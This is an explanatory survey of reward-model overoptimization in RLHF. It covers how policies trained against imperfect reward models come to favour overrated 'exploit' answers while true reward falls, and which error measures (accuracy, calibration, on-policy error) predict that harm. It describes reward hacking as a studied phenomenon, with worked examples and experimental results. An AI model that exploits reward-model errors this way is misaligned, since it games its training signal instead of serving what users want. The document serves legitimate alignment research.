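# Which measures of reward-model error predict harm from optimization

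## Reward models, their errors and the harm from optimizing them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a number, the proxy reward, to an output such as a chatbot's answer to a question. It stands in for human judgment while another model, the policy, is trained. The policy as it was before this stage of training is called the reference policy. The true reward is what the designers actually want to maximize, and in ordinary training they can observe it only by asking people about one output at a time. Training a policy with a reward model in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions.

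Every reward model is wrong about some outputs. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, including those that the reward model overrates. The policy still improves up to a point, after which the reward model's score, or proxy reward, keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimization, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on held-out examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy earns high scores even on held-out prompts, but those scores no longer match what users want.

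Before training a policy, a developer can measure the reward model's average error on a fixed dataset, its largest error on any possible output, or its largest error across a limited family of distributions. The error on the trained policy's own outputs is harder to measure because that policy does not exist yet. These figures can differ by a factor of a thousand for the same reward model, so it matters which one predicts how much harm will follow.

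### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the raw material of a reward model is usually a set of comparisons. Developers draw two answers to a prompt x from the reference policy, and an annotator picks the better one. The usual statistical model of such choices, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each answer y a hidden quality t(x, y) and lets the choice depend only on the difference in quality:

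P(the annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(t(x, y₁) − t(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two equally good answers each win half the time. An answer that is one unit better wins 73% of the time, and one that is three units better wins 95%.

To build the reward model r, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the weights to minimize the average of

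−log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

over the dataset. The loss is small where the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one, and large where the scores put them the wrong way round by a wide margin.

This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding the constant also doesn't change the optimal policy under KL-penalized training (described below). The difference between a proxy reward and a true reward is therefore meaningful only if both have the same zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that human-written demonstrations scored 0 on average.

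The loss is also an average over the comparisons in the dataset. If the reference policy gives a kind of answer once in a thousand samples, that kind appears in about two of every thousand comparisons, so the reward model can score it very wrongly with little effect on the loss. Label noise makes this worse. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the labels as noisy, subjective and inconsistent across annotators.

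### Best-of-n, PPO and the exponential tilt

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling: draw n answers from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. No weights change, but the distribution of answers does. Researchers measure the shift with the KL divergence. Writing π for the new policy, π₀ for the reference policy and E_π for an average over π's outputs, it is

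KL(π ‖ π₀) = E_π[log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)].

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as π puts more probability on answers that π₀ rarely gives.

For best-of-n, much of the literature computes the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. This grows so slowly that reaching 10 nats takes an n of around 60,000, according to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when each answer is so improbable that n draws rarely contain a repeat. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. Mroueh (2024) derived similar bounds for other divergences in *Information Theoretic Guarantees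 For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the better-scored answers more likely, within a limit on how far one update can go. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so that the reward for an answer becomes r(x, y) − β(log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)). Averaged over the policy's answers, that is

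E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

A smaller β weakens the penalty and allows stronger optimization. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token (the word fragment a language model emits at each step) to limit overoptimization.

This objective has an exact optimum. Multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β), and divide by the sum Z(x) of these products so that the probabilities add up to 1:

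π_β(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms and solving for r gives r = β(log π_β − log π₀) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_β) for any policy π. The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β is the only optimum. This policy is called the exponential tilt of the reference policy, and PPO only approximates it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

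Small errors become large because of the exponential. Halving β squares the factor that multiplies each answer's probability, so an overrated answer that starts out very rare can end up with most of the policy's probability.

### Four measures of error, and regret

The error on one output is e(x, y) = r(x, y) − t(x, y), once r and t have the same zero point and scale.

- Average error is E_D|e|, where D is a fixed distribution, often that of the reference policy's outputs. Common variants are the mean squared error and the loss of accuracy, accuracy being the share of output pairs that the reward model ranks in the right order.
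- On-policy error is E_π[e], the mean signed error on outputs sampled from the policy π in question.
- Worst-case error is the maximum of |e| over all possible outputs.
- Distributionally robust error is the maximum of E_Q|e| over all distributions Q in a stated uncertainty set.

The robust error ranges from the average error, when the uncertainty set contains only D, to the worst-case error, when the set contains every distribution.

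Harm here means regret, the true reward lost by optimizing the proxy instead of the true reward under the same limits. With a KL budget of K nats, regret is the highest E_π[t] of any policy within the budget, minus the E_π[t] of the policy that maximizes the proxy within that budget.

On-policy error has a special place among the four, because averages are linear:

E_π[r] − E_π[t] = E_π[r − t] = E_π[e].

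A policy's proxy reward differs from its true reward by exactly the reward model's mean signed error on that policy's outputs. A developer who sees the proxy reward rise during training needs to know this error to work out the true reward, but it can't be measured before training because it depends on the trained policy's outputs.

A reward model's mean squared error under the reference policy π₀, written ε², bounds its average error under another policy π, with a multiplier C that depends on π. Reweighting from π₀ to π and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |E_π[e]| ≤ √(C ε²), where C = E_π[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call C the coverage coefficient. It is 1 for the reference policy itself and grows as a policy concentrates on answers that the reference policy rarely gives. They also proved that, for any method that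 works from samples and proxy scores, and any C of at least 16 that some policy can attain, there is a case in which the method falls short of a policy with coverage coefficient at most C by at least ¼√(C ε²). A small average error therefore guarantees little when the reference policy rarely gives the best answers.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy gives three kinds of answer to a prompt. Good answers make up 10% and have true and proxy rewards of 1. Neutral answers make up 89.9% and have true and proxy rewards of 0. The remaining 0.1% are exploits, with a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 3.

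This reward model is excellent by most standards. It errs only on the exploit, by 4, so its mean absolute error under the reference policy is 0.001 × 4 = 0.004. It correctly ranks 98.9% of pairs of answers that differ in true reward. Its worst-case error is 4, and its robust error is between 0.004 and 4, depending on the uncertainty set.

At β = 1, the exponential tilt multiplies the good answers' probability by e, about 2.7, and the exploit's by e³, about 20, before renormalization. At β = 0.25, the factors are about 55 and 163,000. For each value in the regret column, the budget is the KL in the same row.

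| Policy | Good | Neutral | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | On-policy error | KL (nats) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10.0% | 89.9% | 0.1% | 0.103 | 0.099 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 22.8% | 75.5% | 1.7% | 0.279 | 0.211 | 0.067 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| β = 2/3 | 31.2% | 62.6% | 6.3% | 0.500 | 0.249 | 0.251 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| β = 0.5 | 36.2% | 44.0% | 19.8% | 0.955 | 0.164 | 0.791 | 1.20 | 0.59 |
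| β = 0.25 | 3.2% | 0.5% | 96.2% | 2.919 | −0.930 | 3.850 | 6.55 | 1.93 |

As β falls, the tilt at first raises true reward, which more than doubles by β = 1 and peaks at about 0.25 near β = 2/3. True reward drops below its starting value once β is under roughly 0.47, and at β = 0.25 nearly every answer is the exploit. Regret is already positive at β = 1, where the policy is still improving, because optimizing the true reward directly would have raised it to 0.26 at the same distance of 0.10 nats from the reference. Regret is far greater at β = 0.25, because a policy that gives only good answers is log 10 = 2.30 nats from the reference, well within the budget of 6.55 nats.

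The average error on the reference policy's outputs, the accuracy and the worst-case error are the same in every row of the table because they depend on the reward model and not on the optimized policy. None of them alone can distinguish the run that doubles the true reward from the run that destroys it. The bound with C does better at the harmful end. At β = 0.25, C is about 926 and ε² is 0.016, which gives a bound of 3.85, almost equal to the actual error. At β = 1, the bound is 0.15, more than twice the actual error of 0.067.

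The harm also depends on the method of optimization. Beirami and colleagues' formula for best-of-n probabilities gives the exploit a share of 1 − 0.999ⁿ and the neutral answers a share of 0.899ⁿ. True reward peaks at 0.91 when n = 38, at a KL of 2.19 nats (the standard formula gives 2.66). An exponential tilt with a KL of about 2.1 nats gives a true reward of about zero. The tilt depends on the size of the score, but best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, so its result would be the same if the exploit scored 3,000 instead of 3. Best-of-n also fails eventually, with the exploit making up 63% of the answers and true reward falling to −0.26 at n = 1,000.

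### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

In practice, no one can observe the true reward directly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked around this by replacing the human annotators with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treating its score, the gold reward, as the true reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, holding back 10% of the pairs to compute a validation loss. Finally, they optimized GPT-3 family policies against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and measured the gold reward as optimization progressed. They set the KL penalty to zero in most of the PPO runs.

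Gold reward rose and then fell, and simple curves fitted it well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let a and b be fitted coefficients that differ between methods and reward models. With gold reward set to 0 at the start, the curves are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)
PPO: R(d) = d(a − b log d).

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) with a gold reward of a²/(4b), and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. The researchers acknowledged that the second form cannot be right very near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, where its prediction held.

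Larger reward models did better. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training comparisons, the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For PPO, the same value of *a* fit all sizes, and larger reward models helped only by lowering *b*, the coefficient that governs the decline. This made it possible to predict the peak gold reward from the reward model's size.

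More data also helped, but the researchers found no clean law for how a and b depend on the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed close to chance and optimizing against them gained little. Above that, all of them improved with more data. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons produced a clear gain, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

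The most relevant finding on error measures concerns validation loss, a kind of average error on the reference policy's outputs. Gao and colleagues conjectured that two reward models with equal validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss. They compared the loss with the gold reward at n = 1,000 and reported weak evidence for the conjecture. All their proxies shared an architecture, a source of answers and a labeler, so errors on common answers and errors on rare ones may well have shrunk together. The worked example above shows how these two kinds of error can differ, and later experiments found that accuracy predicts regret only imperfectly.

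PPO needed a much larger KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and also to overoptimize, so the researchers advised against comparing methods by KL. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward. A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward attainable at a given KL. It only stopped the policy earlier, though the researchers warned that this could depend on the training settings. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

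If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed, expected gold reward would keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores lose their connection with quality. The usual countermeasure is to collect fresh labels on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. On Gao and colleagues' PPO curve, if a and b stay constant and distances add up across rounds, splitting a run into k such rounds raises the final gold reward by b d log k.

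The gold model makes the design convenient but is also its main weakness, because it is another language model of the same family and a proxy may share its errors. In the published version of the paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) added that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably worsens as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The method also leaves out any mismatch between what annotators choose and what people want.

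### Later changes to the design

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. In one version of the dataset they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time or more. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. They trained five copies of each proxy from different random seeds and optimized either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Neither method led to overoptimization under best-of-n, up to n = 12,500, while optimizing the plain average did when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the two methods also needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which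 reduced performance considerably.

Overoptimization can also be measured without a gold model. Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2022, before Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment appeared. As Lambert describes it, they split preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, optimized the policy against one and scored it with both. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no explicit reward model. They used GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold reward and found that the PPO curve still fitted, with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

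*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeats the 2022 experiment on a much larger scale to study the effect of the amount of data, which the earlier work left open. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, the proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and the number of comparisons, M, ranges from 600 to 300,000. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt, using best-of-n and the exponential tilt, which they computed by reweighting those answers, without PPO training. The peak gain in gold reward grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this form explained 99.2% of the variance, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, a statistically indistinguishable result, but the tests on the two larger proxies favored √(log M). Under either form, returns diminish steeply, and √(log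 M) rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The pattern also held when labels were drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them.

Aouad and colleagues prove a theorem that supports the curve. In a simplified model where answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of the reference can gain more than σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, since a larger budget does not raise this limit. The theorem does not limit the damage from optimization. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, so the expected true reward equals the expected proxy reward for every policy that can use those data.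 On-policy error then averages zero, and the true reward levels off, whereas the gold reward measured by Gao, Schulman and Hilton fell.

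## Ten reward models with corrupted labels

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a fixed set of answer pairs. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether accuracy predicts regret. They trained ten reward models of varying quality and optimized a policy against each. More accurate reward models generally produced better policies, but models of similar accuracy could produce very different ones.

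### Each model in turn as the true reward

Wen and colleagues pooled eight public preference datasets and kept 112,400 comparisons after filtering. They made ten versions of this data, each with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a different share of pairs. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on each version to produce ten reward models. Any one of them could serve as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies. This variant of the gold-model design gives 90 pairings of a proxy with a true reward.

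The policy also started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers optimized it against each reward model by best-of-n with n = 1,280 (a KL divergence of about 6.2 nats by the standard formula) and by PPO with no KL penalty. The prompts came from RewardBench, a public test set with a better and a worse answer to each prompt. Removing duplicates left 2,733 prompts, and the researchers measured the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench's original answers to them.

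Exact regret is hard to compute here, because no one knows the best possible policy and PPO runs end at different distances from the reference. Wen and colleagues estimated it with the normalised drop ratio, or NDR:

NDR = (E_π[t] − E_π₀[t]) / (E_π\*[t] − E_π₀[t]).

Here π is the policy optimized against the proxy, π\* is the policy optimized against the true reward with the same settings, and π₀ is the reference policy. If π₀ has an average true reward of 0, π\* reaches 4 and π reaches 3, the NDR is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that π matches the average true reward of π\*, and a negative ratio means that π does worse than π₀. Regret, as a share of the gain from optimizing the true reward, is 1 − NDR.

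### How well accuracy predicted the outcome

The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and NDR, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. Squaring these values gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounted for, 57% for best-of-n and 37% for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy still varied considerably in NDR under both methods.

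A developer choosing one reward model cares most about whether the most accurate candidate gives the best policy. Wen and colleagues ranked the candidates' policies by NDR and averaged the reciprocal rank of the policy trained with the most accurate proxy. This average would be 1 if the most accurate proxy always gave the best policy, and about 0.31 if the proxy were chosen at random from nine candidates. The average was 0.633 for best-of-n and 0.517 for PPO.

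Accuracy may predict best-of-n results better because both depend only on the ranking of answers. Wen and colleagues gave a different explanation, that best-of-n is the more local and stable form of optimization. Reporting the two correlations to three decimals overstates their precision, since the 90 pairings come from only ten reward models and ten policies per method.

### Which answers and prompts to test on

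Measuring accuracy on answers from the model that developers are about to optimize might improve the prediction. Wen and colleagues built test sets from the answers of four models and recomputed the rank correlations.

| Source of the test answers | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench answers | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Llama-3-8B, the policy's own model | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
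| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |

The policy's own model gave the best prediction for PPO and the worst for best-of-n. Its figures differ from those in the other rows by 0.04 to 0.12. Results across repeated samples of test answers had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The answers came from the policy before optimization, so this did not test on-policy error for the trained policy.

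The quality of the compared answers mattered more. The researchers sorted several answers to each prompt into bins by true reward, then drew the two answers in each pair from different bins. Pairs of a middling and a poor answer gave the best prediction for best-of-n, while pairs of a good and a middling answer worked best for PPO. The best-of-n result is puzzling because selecting one answer in 1,280 should depend mostly on how the reward model ranks very good answers.

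The correlation between accuracy and outcome also depended on the choice of prompts. Under best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics, while accuracy on other categories of prompt had correlations of 0.24 to 0.34. Under PPO, the correlation for mathematics accuracy was only 0.145. Wen and colleagues suggested that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO training, because it changes one set of weights for all of them. When they had GPT-4o reword a growing share of the test prompts, the correlation for PPO fell steadily, but simple paraphrasing had less effect on best-of-n.

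Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. The larger benefit was reliability, since the standard deviation between repeated samples fell by more than half. When the total number of answers was fixed, using more answers per prompt generally helped more than using more prompts. When the number of noisy pairwise comparisons was fixed instead, this still held for best-of-n but not consistently for PPO.

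### Why calibration error predicted almost nothing

A reward model's scores also imply how confident it is, since the Bradley–Terry formula turns a score difference into a probability that the higher-scoring answer is better. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers group pairs of answers into bins by score difference, find the gap between implied and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of pairs.

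In the test with five answers per prompt, calibration error had a rank correlation with the outcome of only 0.173 for best-of-n and 0.063 for PPO. Choosing a reward model by calibration error gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.364 for best-of-n and 0.382 for PPO, not far above the 0.31 for a random choice.

One reason is that calibration depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score changes the implied probabilities but not the answer that best-of-n selects. Without a KL penalty, it also doesn't change which policy has the highest expected proxy reward.

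Flipping labels also shrinks the score differences that fit the data. If the first answer of a pair wins with probability P and researchers then flip a share p of the labels, it wins in the new data with probability p + (1 − 2p)P. With p = 0.3, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.66, and the fitted score difference falls from 2.2 to 0.66. The same answer still scores higher for any p below one half.

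Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, observed this shrinkage in trained reward models. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, flipping 30% of the labels lowered the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086, because the noise made an overconfident model less confident. Among models that differ mainly in their share of flipped labels, a low calibration error can therefore indicate worse data.

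The near-zero correlation may not hold for other reward models. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated public reward models also tended to be accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared two automated judges as rewards for training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. One judge had about half the calibration error on the policy's own answers (0.074 against 0.141), but this advantage only partly carried over to the trained policy. For some groups of answers, neither judge gave the policy a usable signal.

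### What random error would predict

Wen and colleagues worked out how accuracy would relate to overoptimization if a reward model's errors were pure noise. Suppose that the proxy reward is r = t + z. Over the reference policy's answers, the true reward t is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ_t², and z is independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance σ_z². An answer with proxy reward c then has an expected true reward of d × c, where

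d = σ_t² / (σ_t² + σ_z²).

So d is the share of a gain in proxy reward that is real.

Accuracy also depends on d. For two random answers, let Δt and Δr be the differences in true and proxy reward. Both are normal with mean 0, and their correlation is √d. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when Δt and Δr have the same sign.

To find how often that happens, rescale both differences to have variance 1. Call the first u, and write the second as √d u + √(1 − d) v, where v is normal with variance 1 and independent of u. The point (u, v) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The lines on which the two differences are zero cross at an angle of arccos √d, and the signs disagree in the two opposite wedges between the lines. Those wedges make up a share arccos(√d)/π of the circle, so

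accuracy = 1 − arccos(√d)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π.

Wen and colleagues left this relation as an integral and solved it numerically. At 75% accuracy, arcsin(√d) is π/4, which gives d = 0.5, so half of any gain in proxy reward is real.

The same assumptions give the NDR for best-of-n. Let m be the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Selecting by true reward raises true reward by m σ_t. Selecting by the proxy raises the proxy reward by m √(σ_t² + σ_z²). A share d of that increase is a gain in true reward, so true reward rises by √d m σ_t. The NDR is therefore √d for every n.

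| Accuracy | Real share of proxy gain, d | NDR for best-of-n, √d |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

### Where the ten models depart from it

If errors were random in this way, a developer would only need to know accuracy. But Wen and colleagues found outliers when they plotted their estimates of d against accuracy. They normalized the reward scores before estimating d, and if this gave both rewards the same variance, they were measuring √d. That would shift the whole curve but wouldn't explain the outliers.

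Their plots of true reward during best-of-n provide clearer evidence. The plots cover proxies with accuracies of roughly 70% to 80% under two choices of true reward. True reward rose and barely declined later when it was defined by the model trained on unflipped labels, but it eventually fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when the model trained with 15% of labels flipped was used instead. Independent normal noise cannot cause such a fall, because √d m σ_t keeps growing with n.

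The decline means that some errors were concentrated among the answers with the highest proxy scores. Accuracy over ordinary pairs barely reflects such errors. The reward model in the earlier worked example had 98.9% accuracy, which would imply d = 0.999 if its errors were normal noise, but strong optimization against it drove true reward far below its starting value. Accuracy is also the same whichever of two reward models counts as the truth, but optimizing one can do more damage than optimizing the other.

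Wen and colleagues attributed the departures to unidentified outside variables and to forms of Goodhart's law other than selection on noise. In the version published at ICLR in 2025, they concluded more cautiously that accuracy can fail to fully capture potential overoptimization. Selection among normally distributed variables describes the larger experiment by Aouad and colleagues well, but they picked the best n for each proxy, so their fits cover the peak but not the decline after it.

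### What flipped labels leave out

Random flips are a mild kind of corruption. Shen and colleagues trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four datasets and found that the models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy when 30% of labels were flipped. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench with a quarter of its labels randomized and still scored 0.722 with three quarters. Flips mostly add the kind of random error for which accuracy is most informative, so the correlations of 0.75 and 0.61 probably overstate how useful accuracy is as a predictor.

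Human labeling errors are less evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) partly imitated this by making mislabeling more likely when two answers had similar true rewards.

Errors that lean in one direction are more dangerous, because more data doesn't average them out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers annotators whose condition, such as fatigue, pushes their choices in a consistent direction on certain prompts, with the example of a preference shifting from 50% to 53%. That score difference of only 0.12 would hardly affect accuracy, but an exponential tilt with β = 0.05 would multiply the odds of the favored answer by 11.

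Accuracy predicts the results of optimization less well when reward models differ in more than their share of flipped labels. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models against 13 varied reward models using RLOO, an alternative to PPO that needs less compute. Accuracy had a rank correlation below 0.4 with the gain in true reward, and for some language models the correlation was negative. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 for reward models that write out their reasoning, all with accuracies between 73% and 76%. A score that also included the quality of the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95. Among eight strong reward models in *RewardBench 2* (2025), accuracy scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the PPO policies trained with them averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on downstream benchmarks, and the least accurate reward model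 produced the best policy. Such narrow ranges make any correlation hard to detect.

Shang and colleagues also proved, in a simplified setting, that some errors do no harm and others help. Reinforcement learning rarely raises the probability of an answer whose proxy reward is below the policy's current average, so misranking two such answers usually does little harm. Underrating a mediocre answer can even speed up learning. In one of their simulations, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre answer started out more likely than the best one, training on the true reward got stuck on the mediocre answer, while training on a proxy that scored it −1 went directly to the best answer. A version of accuracy that ignores errors below the average usually predicted outcomes better, but its correlation with them also stayed under 0.4.

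The gold-model design is weakest when the proxy and the gold model are alike, and Wen and colleagues' ten models share a base model, prompts and answers. Their experiment can't detect the harm from optimizing toward a mistake that all ten share. Shang and colleagues used a separate reward model as the ground truth and saw similar trends when they used a second reward model or a GPT model instead, so their weak correlations are less likely to come from the quirks of one judge. These judges are all still language models, whereas researchers can check the answer to a mathematics problem without one.

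## Mathematics tests and human votes

Two studies tested which kind of benchmark best predicts how good a policy will be after optimization. One used the correctness of mathematics answers as the true reward, and the other used votes by a chatbot's users, which are a noisier measure. Both tested public reward models from many developers. These models differ in much more than their share of flipped labels, unlike the ten that Wen and colleagues trained.

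Most benchmarks measure accuracy, which reflects average error on a fixed set of answers. *RewardBench* (2024) established this approach with items on chat, reasoning and safety. Each mathematics item pairs a person's correct solution with an incorrect one from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF.

### Regret as an area between two curves

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied 14 public reward models. Nine score a whole solution. The other five are process reward models, which score each step, and the researchers combined the step scores using the geometric mean.

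They first needed a single number for the effect of optimizing against each reward model. They drew 1,024 solutions to each of the 500 problems in MATH500, a standard test at high school level. They then applied best-of-n for values of n up to 1,024, or 5.93 nats by the standard formula, and recorded how often the selected solution was correct. To these results they fitted the best-of-n curve from Gao and colleagues, x(a − b x), where x is the square root of the KL divergence. Let g be the fitted curve for selection by the proxy, and f the curve for selection by the true reward. Their "degree of overoptimization" is

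γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx,

where k marks the end of the tested range.

The gap between f and g at each n is the regret of best-of-n, so γ is the average regret over the range of n, as a share of the average gain from selecting by the true reward. It is 0 for a proxy that selects as well as the true reward does and 1 for a proxy that selects no better than chance. The name is a little misleading, because random scoring gives a γ of 1 even though true reward never rises and then falls. γ ranged from 0.42 to 0.99 when the policy was MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a mathematics model. When the policy was the general-purpose Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one reward model reached 1.02, so it chose slightly worse than chance.

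Kim and colleagues also computed γ using the strongest of the 14 reward models in place of correctness. The results were similar, and all figures below use correctness.

Measuring γ requires scoring 512,000 solutions for every reward model. A benchmark of a few thousand solutions that predicted γ would be far cheaper.

### Sixteen benchmark designs

Kim and colleagues built 16 benchmarks from the same 500 problems. They varied the source of the correct and incorrect solutions, the number of each, and the scoring rule. For each design they computed r², the share of the variation in γ that a straight-line fit to the benchmark scores accounts for. The table shows eight of the designs.

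| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Scoring rule | r², MetaMATH-Mistral | r², Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | GPT-4 without RLHF | One pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | GPT-4 without RLHF | One pair | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Human | One, from a random model | One pair | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | One pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, in three styles | GPT-4o, in three styles | Average of nine pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
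| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from random models | Correct one must beat all nine | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Average of nine pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Every correct one must beat every incorrect one | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first row is RewardBench's own mathematics test, whose scores had almost no relation to γ (r² = 0.03). Changing only the correct solutions or only the incorrect ones raised r² a little. Changing both raised it to 0.82, although each problem still had only one pair of solutions.

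Length explains much of this. People skip steps that they do in their heads, so the human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while machine-generated solutions averaged 407. In RewardBench's pairs the correct solution is usually the short one, so a reward model can score well just by preferring short text. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project ranked 95.1% of these pairs correctly. After GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions step by step, the reward model's accuracy fell to 20.2%, far below chance. Its best-of-64 selections solved 26.2% of problems, the worst result among the 14 reward models. RewardBench also underrated ReasonEval-7B, a process reward model that ranked only 14.8% of the pairs correctly. Its best-of-64 selections solved 37.0% of problems, the ninth-best result.

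Style variations did not solve the problem. RM-Bench, another benchmark from 2024, presents each solution in a concise version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. The fifth row of the table copies this format, and its r² was only 0.41. Kim and colleagues suspected that length differences between the styles caused the low r², but when they recomputed the score from same-style pairs alone, r² fell to 0.34.

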